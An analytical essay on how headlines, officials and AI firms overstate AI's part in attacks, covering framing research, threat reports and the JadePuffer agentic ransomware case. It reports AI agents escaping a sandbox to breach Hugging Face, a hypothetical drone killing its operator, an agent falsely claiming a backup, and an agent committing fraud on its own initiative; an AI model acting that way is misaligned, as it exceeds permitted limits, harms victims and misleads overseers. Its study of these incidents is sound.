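# How headlines and officials overstate the role of AI in attacks

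## What it can mean to say that AI carried out an attack

Attacks that involve artificial intelligence (AI) range from a fraudulent email that a chatbot drafted to a break-in at a company's servers in which software carried out every technical step. Newspapers, officials and the companies that make AI often describe both the same way, saying that AI hacked a firm or built a weapon. The wording matters because the remedy depends on what happened. If a thief used a chatbot to correct the spelling in a letter, investigators need to find the thief, but if a program broke into a company that nobody had told it to attack, the people who built and ran the program need to explain why it did.

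The familiar case is a *misuse incident*, in which a person uses an AI system to cause harm, or tries to. Sometimes the system is a chatbot, which answers and then waits for the next message. Many recent incidents involve an *AI agent*, a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model joined to an execution loop and to tools such as a browser, a messaging account or a place to run code. The loop gives the model the tools' results, carries out what the model proposes, and repeats.

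### Four roles for AI in an attack

Suppose a swindler wants a bakery's bookkeeper to pay for flour that nobody delivered. AI could play any of four roles in the fraud.

The AI could be a **source of information**. The swindler asks a chatbot how small firms approve invoices and does everything else without AI. An accountant might have given the same information.

It could mean that AI **made a component** of the attack. For example, a model writes a false invoice and a convincing letter to go with it, and a swindler sends them.

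The AI could **carry out the steps** of the attack. The swindler gives an agent the bakery's name, a mailbox and a bank account number, then takes no further part. The agent finds the bookkeeper's address, sends the invoice, answers her questions about the delivery date and chases the payment for a week.

The AI could also be the **chooser of the goal**. For example, the owner of a struggling mill tells an agent to bring in cash by Friday, and the agent bills the bakery for flour that the mill never sent. The owner may well be to blame for letting the agent act freely, but no person chose to commit fraud or to target the bakery.

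*Direction* means choosing an attack's goal and target and supplying the means. *Execution* means carrying out the individual steps once somebody has set the goal. *Autonomy* is the degree to which an AI system acts without human decisions, and a system can have a lot of it in execution and none in direction. For example, a swindler who makes no decisions during a week's holiday still directs the fraud that an AI system carries out in that time.

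Security researchers have drawn up scales that roughly match these roles. *A double-edged bleeding edge*, from the research team at the security firm Sophos, sorts attackers' use of AI into three grades. In an "AI-generated" attack, the model produces an item such as a scam letter and a human takes over. In an "AI-augmented" attack, the model works while the attack is running, for instance by composing commands for malicious software on the victim's machine. In an "AI-orchestrated" attack, an agent performs the actions, and Sophos compares the human to a passenger who sets the destination. A person supplies the direction even in this top grade, so the scale has no grade for the mill owner's agent.

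*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars to sort security software from Level 0 (no tools) to Level 5, where AI handles every task in all conditions without human intervention. These levels measure how much of the work people have handed over, but not who wanted it done.

Real attacks also mix the roles. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody attacked several Mexican government organisations with the help of OpenAI's GPT and Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic. The models wrote scripts and tools, which falls in the lowest of Sophos's grades, but Sophos places parts of the same campaign in the highest.

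### Four ways to overstate AI's part

A writer describing AI's part in an attack can be wrong about autonomy, the outcome, the difference AI made, or intent. These mistakes are separate, so a writer who avoids one can still make the others.

Reports overstate an AI's autonomy when they call it independent even though a person directed it. Coverage of JadePuffer, an extortion attack that became public in July 2026, described an operation without any human oversight, but a person had chosen the victim, according to the Ukrainian news story *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026). People often direct AI in this way. In Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, AI executed or coordinated the steps in a majority of the hacking operations, while people set the targets and reviewed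 the stolen data.

Reports get the outcome wrong when they present an attempt as a success. In May 2026 Google reported that criminals had used AI to build a working "zero-day" exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Further down, SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) explains that the criminals planned to use it on a mass scale, but that their own errors probably got in the way. The headline is accurate about the exploit, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the attack worked. Similarly, in Anthropic's case of a weapons cell in Yemen that wrote rocket guidance software with Claude, the one field test appears to have failed. Counts of attempts can mislead in the same way. Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of the release of fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language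 for websites, but most did not work, according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*.

In this field, *uplift* means the change that AI makes to an attacker's chance of success, or to the speed, scale or severity of the harm, compared with the same attacker without AI. An attacker can use AI without getting any uplift from it. Google's researchers now assume that every attacker uses AI in some capacity, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. If that is right, readers learn almost nothing from being told only that an attacker used AI. Even heavy use can make little difference. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on bird flu, but Anthropic's safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged the help to be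 mainly clerical.

The bird flu work also shows how intent gets overstated. It was one of five biology cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, all involving research that could be used for medicine or weapons. The company wrote of the scientists involved, "We do not assert that they intended harm." Leong (2026) covered the same cases under the headline *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, which leaves no doubt about intent, because an attempt to build a weapon requires someone who wants one.

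The full headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) was more careful and spoke of misuse "that could have supported biological weapons". It is roughly accurate about intent but less exact about outcome, because in two of the five cases Anthropic's filter, by design, left the work largely unimpeded until the company banned the accounts.

The best recent example is a system described in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which the company's threat intelligence group published on 16 November 2026. The system compares widely used software before and after a security fix, works out what flaw the fix was for, writes an exploit and runs it. According to Otto, Google's analysts believe this was the first cyberattack in which AI ran every stage of the intrusion with no human in the loop. The Jerusalem Post's article on it has the browser title *Google reports first-ever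 autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*. That title fairly describes how the attack was carried out but misleads about who directed it, since the article's first sentence attributes the tool to Russian-speaking hackers. The headline on the page does name them.

The word "autonomous" can also describe the AI accurately but mislead readers about who did the damage. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, used it for a campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent looked for vulnerable targets, found tools and began attacks without human intervention. However, the confirmed impact came from manual exploitation.

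Someone on guard against hype is likely to make the opposite of each of these four mistakes. Sophos complains that people discussing AI threats either make unverified claims or dismiss it all as old techniques with new branding. Those who dismiss the threats overlook speed. ITPro describes an attacker who, in less than six hours, used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of login credentials. Stealing passwords is old, but doing it at that pace used to take a larger group. Such attacks don't always fail, either. In one theft that Anthropic described, the attackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, then collected access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work.

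People can hide their intent by being vague. One of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases told Claude to keep the identities of a toxin and of viral proteins vague in progress reports. That does not prove a weapons programme, but such ambiguous evidence does not show that the work was innocent either.

Finally, AI can carry out an attack without a human attacker directing it. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated network defence, reports that in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, through thousands of separate actions at machine speed. The agents were models under evaluation at OpenAI, and Chocron and colleagues describe one that escaped its sandbox, the sealed test environment. OpenAI had set up the evaluation, but no hacker directed the intrusion, so a headline about hackers using AI would have been wrong. By 11 August, ABC News'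 *'A concern to all'* (2026) had reported a string of autonomous hacks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed.

Cautious statements can also become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, reported no known end-to-end cyberattack by general-purpose AI in the real world. In early September, Google had not observed a fully autonomous attack in the wild, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Ten weeks later, Google had observed one. Its claim of a "first" covers only *threat actors*, the industry's term for people who attack on purpose, so the July break-in at Hugging Face does not contradict it.

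### From server logs to the record

Most people who repeat a claim about an AI attack have never seen the evidence for it. The evidence begins as traces on computers, and different parties hold different pieces of it.

The victim's logs show which machines connected, what they tried and what they took, but not who decided on those actions. One of the security experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI that has escaped control, had not yet seen AI-driven attacks differ significantly from human-directed ones at the level of the individual action. The company that hosts the model can see the messages going into it, the replies and the account that paid for them, but not what the agent then did in the outside world. Chocron and colleagues call this an observability gap, and Hugging Face encountered it when it was attacked. Its staff detected and contained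 the attack but had no standard way to learn whose agent it was. OpenAI separately noticed something odd in its evaluation, and it became clear whose agent it was only when the two investigations were connected.

If the attacker runs a model on private hardware, no AI company holds any logs. Investigators then have to find the attacker's own files, and Google's November finding relied on such material. Otto reports that the analysts had Russian-language comments in the code, victim data on a staging server (a machine where attackers store tools and stolen data), and a configuration file that showed where to enter access keys for "auto-exploitation". The configuration file is evidence of human direction in an attack that ran by itself, because somebody had to supply the keys.

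An examiner who has an agent's complete files can learn more. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent program OpenClaw, traces the steps from a user's request through the model's written reasoning to the action. It then sorts each action into one of four classes: the user directly instructed it, the agent derived it from an ambiguous instruction, the agent initiated it, or nobody can tell which. Police may get comparable material by seizing a phone or asking an AI company for chat logs under a legal order.

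The public first hears of attacks involving AI through a police press conference or a *threat report*, a document in which an AI developer or security firm describes malicious activity it has detected. The developer or firm has seen evidence that readers have not, and it chooses what to include. Google (2026) based its May report on cases handled by its incident response unit Mandiant, on its Gemini model, and on its own research. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it found, rather than typical misuse.

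Some threat reports include *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as server addresses and file signatures. Other organisations can search their own logs for these traces to learn whether the same attacker has been there. They can't use them to confirm what the AI contributed, because the proof is in conversations that the AI company keeps. For the biology cases, Anthropic also withheld the institutions, countries and biological agents, saying that naming the scientists could expose them to harm. That is a reasonable concern, but it means outsiders have to take the company's word.

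The company may also have something to sell. On the day of its November report, Google published a second post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), which presents the shift to autonomous attacks together with Google's own AI defence product. The finding can still be true, but *framing*, the choice of which aspects of an event to stress, can begin before any journalist is involved.

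Reporters usually work from the threat report and any interviews they can get about it. Officials then quote the report or the coverage. Databases come last and log an *AI incident* when they judge that a harm is linked to an AI system, though they differ on how close the link must be. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Hoffmann drew on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection that held more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. She warns that it overrepresents incidents that attract attention, because it depends on journalism, and that outsiders generally cannot tell which model was involved. An editor there may be reading an article about a company's account of logs that only the company holds. The entries are then counted in statistics. Sophos gives the hypothetical example of a 300 per cent rise in AI-related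 incidents, which would mean nothing if it combined scam emails written by a chatbot with coding agents that had installed tainted software by accident.

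## How headlines assign the action to AI

A headline has room for about ten words, so some framing is unavoidable. *Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Robert Entman, provides the definition that many researchers use. Writers frame an event by selecting and stressing parts of it that favour a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame or what to do about it. A framed account can be entirely true. "Thief breaks into pharmacy" and "Faulty lock lets thief into pharmacy" could describe the same burglary, but readers of the second headline are more likely to check their own locks.

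In stories about attacks that involve AI, much of the framing comes down to grammar, and in particular to which noun gets the verb.

### One theft, three headlines

Take ITPro's example of the attacker who stole passwords with a coding chatbot in under six hours. An editor could put any of these invented headlines on it:

- AI steals thousands of passwords in six hours
- Hacker uses AI to steal thousands of passwords in six hours
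- AI-powered attack steals thousands of passwords in six hours

The wording "AI steals" omits the person who used the AI to steal the passwords. Stealing is deliberate, so the verb also suggests that the software wanted them. A reader who takes the headline literally will think the problem is an out-of-control machine and will expect its makers to fix it.

"Hacker uses AI to steal" makes the attacker the subject again, and the obvious remedy becomes an arrest. But the phrase would apply equally to this attacker and to one who had a chatbot correct the spelling in one email. Readers may also take it to mean that the theft depended on AI, which is a claim about uplift that needs its own evidence.

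The phrase "AI-powered attack" leaves out the attacker. The wording comes from machinery, where a steam-powered pump stops without steam, so it suggests that the attack would have failed without AI. The phrase is also very hard to disprove, because any use of AI seems to satisfy it. "AI-driven" and "AI-enabled" have the same problem.

AI can be the right subject for a headline's verb. "OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face" would be a fair headline for the July 2026 incident, since no hacker directed the attack and the headline identifies whose models they were. When people did direct the attack, a headline can include both their role and the AI's. Otto's article on Google's November finding has the headline "Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack". It makes the hackers the subject of "ran", uses "fully automated AI" to describe the attack, and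 attributes the claim to Google.

### A measure of human-like wording

*ANTHROSCORE* (Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues, 2024) introduces a measure of how far a text treats a technology as a person. The method blanks out the word for the technology, such as "model" or "algorithm", in a sentence. A language model trained to fill gaps then estimates how likely various pronouns are in its place. If "he" or "she" fits better than "it", the rest of the sentence treats the technology as human. A person would fit easily into "the model struggles with long sentences", but less easily into a sentence about the model's poor performance on them.

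The score for a sentence is

A = log (P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns)),

where log is the natural logarithm. A score of 0 means that the two readings are equally likely, and a score of 1 makes the human reading about 2.7 times likelier. The score for a whole text is the average over its sentences. Most sentences about technology fall well below zero. In a random sample the average was −3.28, and at that score the non-human reading is about 27 times likelier.

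To check the measure, two of the researchers labelled 400 sentences without seeing the scores, and the sentences they judged humanising were significantly more likely to score above average. The team then compared the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers with 13,719 headlines, including opening lines, from news articles that cited some of those papers. The headlines scored higher overall and in each of the ten largest fields. They still scored higher when the researchers used only the abstracts of papers cited in the news, so journalists' choice of papers does not fully explain the gap. Verbs that distinguished the high-scoring news sentences included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool".

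These headlines were about research, and headlines about attacks may differ. The score also measures wording, not accuracy. For example, a statement that large language models "don't actually think" scored high, though it doesn't exaggerate their abilities. It is also unclear how human-like wording affects readers. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of the general public in which such language did not necessarily make people trust a technology more.

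Ryazanov and colleagues themselves measured the amount and mood of coverage in 5,846 articles from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, and the articles linked AI more closely with danger. The study can't show that ChatGPT caused the change in mood. Still, the findings mean that by 2023 far more people were seeing this kind of wording, and more often in stories about threats.

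### Where the overstatement starts

Journalists usually get the blame for exaggerated news. The best evidence on whether they deserve it comes from health reporting, where researchers can compare a news story with the press release that prompted it and the scientific paper behind both.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories based on them, against the original papers. They counted a text as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. They rated claims about cause on a seven-step scale, on which "drinking wine linked to cancer risk" ranks below "drinking wine might increase cancer risk", and an unqualified "increases" ranks highest. They also looked for advice that the paper had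 not given and for studies of animals presented as findings about people. Depending on the type of claim, between 33 and 40 per cent of the press releases were already exaggerated before journalists saw them.

News stories mostly followed the press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015 and found the same pattern for two of the three types of claim. The table shows the share of news stories that were exaggerated when the press release was exaggerated and when it was not.

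| Type of claim | Sumner and colleagues: release exaggerated / not exaggerated | Bratton and colleagues: release exaggerated / not exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| Cause claimed from a correlation | 81% / 18% | 82% / 16% |
| Animal study presented as human | 86% / 10% | 72% / 9% |
| Advice to readers | 58% / 17% | 49% / 60% |

The result for advice may have failed to repeat because exaggeration was poorly defined. A journalist who added a sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate would have counted as exaggerating.

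Both studies were observational, so press officers and journalists might have exaggerated the same research independently. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. Nine press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases before publication. For a random selection of these, the researchers suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, though the press offices could refuse it. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of cases where the researchers had suggested such wording and 52 per cent where they had not. The difference was small partly because many of the other press releases were already cautious. When the researchers grouped the press releases by their final wording instead, headlines matched the evidence in 60 per cent of cases where the press release did and 32 per cent where it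 did not, but these groups were not randomly assigned.

The universities and journals did not lose news coverage by being cautious. In the trial, 55 per cent of press releases got coverage whether or not the researchers had tried to align their claims. Sumner and colleagues and Bratton and colleagues also found no clear gain in coverage from exaggerating. In one Dutch study cited by Bratton and colleagues, however, exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news.

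Headline writers are still partly responsible. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* examined medical news on the website of the German physicians' journal and found that 78 of 100 headlines stated a cause without qualification. Only 32 of the 78 corresponding press releases did the same. Adams and colleagues point out that the headline is normally written by a sub-editor rather than the journalist who wrote the story, which puts it one step further from the source.

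Some of this probably applies to AI, because threat reports resemble press releases. The organisation that did the work writes them, and reporters depend on them. The change from "linked to" to "causes" is also much like the change from "attackers used AI" to "AI attacked". A carefully worded threat report will probably get more careful coverage, though some headlines will probably still overstate it.

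These percentages, however, don't apply to AI attacks. The health researchers had a published paper to compare everything against. With an AI attack, the threat report is often the only public account of the evidence, so outsiders can count how often the news goes beyond the report but not how often the report goes beyond the logs. A university press office mainly wants coverage, and the trial suggests it can get that without exaggerating. A security firm also wants customers, and these studies didn't measure whether alarm increases software sales.

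### What readers keep from a headline

Many articles with an overstated headline give the facts correctly further down, as SiliconANGLE's did with Google's zero-day exploit. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested whether an accurate article undoes the effect of a misleading headline. According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 students read made-up news stories, one of which reported a slight recent rise in burglaries within a much larger long-term fall. Half saw a headline about the downward trend, and the other half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up", which was true but left out the long-term fall. On a test afterwards, the students with the fitting headline scored 58 per cent on average and those with the misleading one scored 46.

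With the factual articles, the headlines impaired readers' memory more than their reasoning. StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) quotes a New Yorker account of the research, which says these readers still drew sound conclusions because the headline was so plainly misleading that they allowed for it. Ecker and colleagues also report harm to reasoning, but it seems to have come from opinion pieces, where the headline did not affect memory.

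In another experiment, 47 students read about crimes such as a financial scam, with a photograph of one of the people involved. When the headline was about the culprit, the students viewed the person in the photograph less favorably, even if that person was the victim. Readers may likewise think less of an AI company when its name appears in a headline about a crime that somebody else committed.

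These studies used small groups of students and stories that were not about AI. If the results carry over, someone who reads to the end of an article about an "AI attack" will probably understand that a person was behind it, but may remember that detail less well a week later. Someone who reads only the headline won't see the information that corrects it.

Publishing a correction later has limited effect. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015) explains that early reports of an event often get its cause wrong, and that people keep relying on the mistaken cause when they reason about the event, even after a correction. AI stories are exposed to this problem because what the AI did is often the last thing investigators can establish.

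### Two stories that needed correcting

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's permission for each strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator after the operator repeatedly refused permission. The society's account of the conference presented this as a simulated test, and within days news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had gone rogue and "killed" its operator in a simulation.

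The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment, so no drone had attacked anyone, even in a simulation. The reporters had not invented anything. They had relied on a named officer and a respected professional body, whose account was already wrong about what had happened. Hamilton maintained that the scenario was plausible. The correction does not refute that claim, but it removes the evidence that the drone story had seemed to provide.

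The other story came from *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper by researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security. Its subtitle put the share of ransomware attacks that are "AI-driven" at 80 per cent. (In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.) The researchers had examined some 2,800 incidents and attributed about 80 per cent of them to groups that used AI.

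The MIT Sloan paper counted every attack by a group that uses AI as AI-driven, so a gang that once had a chatbot translate a ransom note could have all its break-ins counted, even if AI played no part in them. In the autumn of 2025 the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper listed nearly every major ransomware group as a user of AI without giving evidence. MIT Sloan took the paper off its website and said that the authors were updating it. The withdrawal shows that the 80 per cent figure had no sound basis, and that "AI-driven" was so loose a term that the problem went unnoticed for months, but it doesn't show that the true share is small.

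### Who gains from a frightening account

Safe Security sells products for managing cyber risk, so it stands to benefit from a paper that makes the risk look bigger. Critics of the AI industry suspect that the companies that build AI models can also profit from describing their own products as dangerous.

The technology historian Lee Vinsel coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself and so advertises the technology's power. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in a later essay that scholars who worry publicly about technology's harms tend to study the newest hyped invention rather than whatever is hurting people now.

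The law professor Kate Klonick applied the idea to OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, observes that OpenAI could have described a badly built test environment with the safeguards turned down. It described models so capable and so persistent that they broke out. In Klonick's words, "The apology doubles as an advertisement". She does not suggest that OpenAI staged anything. Her complaint is that the company told the story of its own failure in a tone of awe, with a sale of its shares to the public approaching. (The headline on her own article, oddly enough, also gives the verb to the AI.)

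Klonick thinks that this framing leads to bad law, which is the last step in Entman's definition. One day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make large AI companies build the means to shut their systems down. She argues that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful and does little about a company that sets up its tests carelessly. That is a fair point, but the bill is weaker evidence for the power of framing than she suggests, because legislators had probably been working on it for longer than a day. The bill would also require companies to report safety incidents, which is on Klonick's own list of better remedies.

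People who distrust the AI companies can overstate AI's role too. On 11 October 2026 hackers took control of the cooling units in hundreds of French supermarkets, and food spoiled. Reuters' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026) put the number at 350 or more. The manufacturer, Danfoss, said that many of the units ran outdated software or had reached the end of their life and no longer got security updates. Investigators also pointed to control systems that anyone could reach over the internet.

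Eleven days later Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, included the refrigerators in a list of recent trouble with AI agents, writing that the attacks "may have been facilitated by agents". Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, found that the link Marcus gave as support led to a Wikipedia page that did not mention AI agents. Politico had meanwhile asked security experts whether agents were involved, and they thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods.

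Sean Lawson, who has studied American debates about cybersecurity, identifies four habits in Marcus's article. *Conflation* is grouping different threats, here bank fraud, deepfakes and even AI's effects on education, so that they look like one large threat. *Strategic ambiguity* is using vague wording that readers can fill in with what they already fear, which is how Lawson reads "may have been facilitated". *Appropriation* is using the alarm caused by one event to warn about another. *Determinism* is presenting a forecast as a certainty.

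Strategic ambiguity is the weakest of these labels, because "strategic" implies a plan, and nobody can establish one from the word "may". Lawson also calls an Associated Press story "a textbook case" of appropriation, which seems harsh. The agency said nobody knew whether AI was involved, then quoted an academic who thought an AI laboratory's experiment might have caused the attack. There was no evidence for that, but it was not far-fetched, since OpenAI had breached an Australian health department's website the month before. The criticism of Marcus is stronger, because the source he offered did not support the claim.

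In an earlier essay, *The Day After 2* (2026), Lawson discusses an Axios report that AI companies are rehearsing for the day after a catastrophic cyberattack, and complains that news media treat such scenarios as evidence of the threat. Hamilton's drone is an extreme case, because the news media mistook a scenario for a test that had been run.

### Why companies should disclose attacks anyway

Even if every suspicion about their motives is correct, AI companies should publish what they know about attacks, because often nobody else can. If a criminal uses a hosted model to break into 40 organisations, the company that hosts the model may be the only one that can see the break-ins are part of one campaign. Organisations the criminal has not reached yet can protect themselves only if they hear about it. A company that kept quiet to avoid looking boastful would leave them exposed.

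An accusation of criti-hype is a poor guide to whether a warning is true, because critics can accuse a company of advertising if it reports an attack and of a cover-up if it doesn't. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to look for other evidence, and the Hugging Face case had some. Five days before OpenAI admitted that the models were its own, Hugging Face, the victim, had publicly described an attack run from start to finish by an autonomous agent system. Hugging Face is an AI company too and may have its own reasons to be impressed, but it was not advertising OpenAI's models, because it did not yet know whose they were.

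Admitting that its models attacked another company also gives regulators and rivals material to use against OpenAI, and Klonick herself says the breach was always going to bring more scrutiny. That risk doesn't prove that an account is honest, but it makes pure invention less likely.

Sceptics who dismiss every such warning also make mistakes. When the Wall Street Journal reported that an AI application had "bullied" an engineer who rejected its code, a post by the Internet Governance Project rightly asked who had set up the application's accounts, whether a person had prompted it to submit the code, and what instructions it had about writing blog posts. But the post also hinted, without offering evidence, that the incident might have been a laboratory experiment. The post argues that signs of autonomy vanish once researchers reveal exactly how they ran their tests. That may be true of some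 tests, but it does not justify assuming the answers in a case where nobody has yet replied to the questions.

Forecasts from interested parties can also come true. Lawson was right that nothing tied AI agents to the French refrigerators, but the academic who told the Associated Press to expect more AI-assisted attacks still made a reasonable prediction. Less than four weeks after Lawson's essay, Google reported the Russian-speaking hackers' automated system.

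A company with a duty to disclose must report the facts but can choose its tone. OpenAI called the July break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", while Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, whom Klonick quotes, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The health trial gives some reason to think that a plainer account than OpenAI's would have reached just as many people, at least for news this big.

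## Who directed the attack and who carried it out

A victim's logs record what an attacker did but not who decided on it, so investigators tend to learn how an attack was carried out before they learn who directed it, if they ever do. Journalists who write about the attack in the meantime lack evidence about who directed it.

### JadePuffer

This happened with JadePuffer, the extortion attack that became public in July 2026. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at the cloud security company Sysdig, published the first account of it in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026). He judged it to be the first documented ransomware operation that a language model drove from start to finish.

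The attack passed through two machines. The first ran Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications, and had a known flaw that let anyone on the internet run code on the machine. The agent searched that machine for passwords and access keys, copied Langflow's database, and set up a way to get back in. It then logged in to the real target, a separate database server, with an administrator's credentials. It encrypted all 1,342 configuration items that the victim's software relied on, left a note demanding Bitcoin, and deleted whole databases. Sysdig counted more than 600 pieces of attack code.

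Sysdig captured that code but never saw a model write it, so Clark had to argue that one did. The code was full of plain-language comments explaining why each action was worth taking, which people rarely write in commands they will use once. The agent also appeared to understand ordinary text that somebody had planted on the target, because its response made sense only if it had grasped the meaning. Sysdig saw this again in sessions weeks apart.

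The best evidence that an AI agent entered the commands was how quickly it fixed errors. At 19:34:36 the agent tried to log in to an administrator account it had just created, and failed. Twelve seconds later it was testing two possible causes at once. Thirty-one seconds after the failure, it sent 15 lines of code that deleted the broken account and created a new one by a different method, and the next login worked. A skilled person could have found the same fix, but would be unlikely to do so that quickly.

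From the beginning, Sysdig had strong evidence about the attack's execution but very little about who directed it. Clark's last item was the Bitcoin address in the ransom note. It is the standard example address in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a live wallet with 737 recorded transactions, so the person behind the attack could have supplied it. Sysdig could not tell which, because it had not seen the agent's instructions. Clark also listed the origin of the administrator's credentials as unknown.

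The news coverage soon lost that distinction. Clark had written that ransomware always had "a human at the keyboard", or at least a human writing its script. On 3 July the phrase "no human at the keyboard" appeared in the headline of The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026). Three days later, on the same site, Constantin (2026) used it again in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, but the summary shown when the article is shared has "no human directing it" instead. The keyboard phrase is about who carried out the attack, and Sysdig had evidence for it. Nobody had evidence that no human directed the attack. Muncaster (2026), in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*, was more careful and at least identified this as a claim in the headline.

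Clark also told CyberScoop, in *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, that "a human still set up and pointed the operation." That person also chose the victim and provided the servers that controlled the attack and held stolen data. The administrator's credentials had come from an earlier break-in elsewhere. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, relays a similar account that Clark gave to TechCrunch.

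| Part of the attack | Who did it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the victim | A person | Clark's later statement |
| Setting up the servers behind the attack | A person | Clark's later statement |
| Obtaining the database server's credentials | Probably a person | Sysdig did not see the agent find them |
| Searching, encrypting and deleting | The agent | Captured code and its timing |
| Picking the Bitcoin address | Unknown | Both explanations fit |

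Clark did not publish evidence that a person chose the victim, and Sysdig still had not seen the agent's instructions. The credentials are the best support for his statement. An agent that arrives with a working administrator password for one particular server probably did not reach it by chance. An agent might also have stolen the password in the earlier break-in, but somebody would still have had to pass it on.

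Most of Sysdig's original account of how the attack was carried out still holds. An AI agent did the technical work from the first machine to the ransom note, and it diagnosed its own failures. No earlier case of this kind seems to be publicly known. Journalists added the claim that nobody directed the attack, and that claim is wrong.

Clark's broader conclusion, that the skill needed to run ransomware "has dropped to whatever it costs to run an agent", is harder to judge. He repeated it to CyberScoop after describing the human's part, but this attacker also needed servers and a stolen password. Silicon Canals argues that the technical phase, which used to require an expert, now costs very little, but that choosing victims and getting credentials still takes a person. That seems right for this attack, although other criminals can buy stolen passwords or have an agent collect them.

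Investigators also need to check the agent's claims about its success. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had backed up the victim's data to another server before deleting the databases, but Sysdig found no evidence of a backup. An investigator who trusted the comment would have reported a data theft that may never have happened.

### What happened to the correction

*Industry Alarmed as First Agentic AI Ransomware Attack Is Discovered* (McCann, 2026) had reported the clarification by 7 July. The next day, the headline of *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) still described the attack as "run entirely by an LLM" (large language model). On 17 July, Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) reported that the attack had run "without a single human directing it". On 20 July, the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy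 AI Models* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, called the attacker "an autonomous AI agent".

The name may have made this worse. Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security firm Expel, pointed out on 6 July that Sysdig had named the operator JadePuffer, but other people were using the name for the agent. Scholes (2026), in *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, quotes his worry that people will blame the AI and forget the criminals who can be held accountable. Sysdig is partly responsible for the confusion, because Clark defined JadePuffer as an "agentic threat actor", meaning an operator who attacks through an AI agent, but then wrote sentences in which the name could refer to either the operator or the agent.

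Writers who acknowledged the person's role sometimes made new mistakes. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) credited "a single hacker" who had used AI agents to automate most of the attack, including negotiating with the victim. This describes the relationship between person and agent correctly, but Sysdig had not said how many people were involved, and it had described a ransom note but no negotiation. McCann wrote that the AI did not acquire its initial access, which confuses the database server with the Langflow machine. The person supplied credentials for the database server. Nobody needed a password for the Langflow machine, and according to Silicon Canals, the agent exploited the flaw there.

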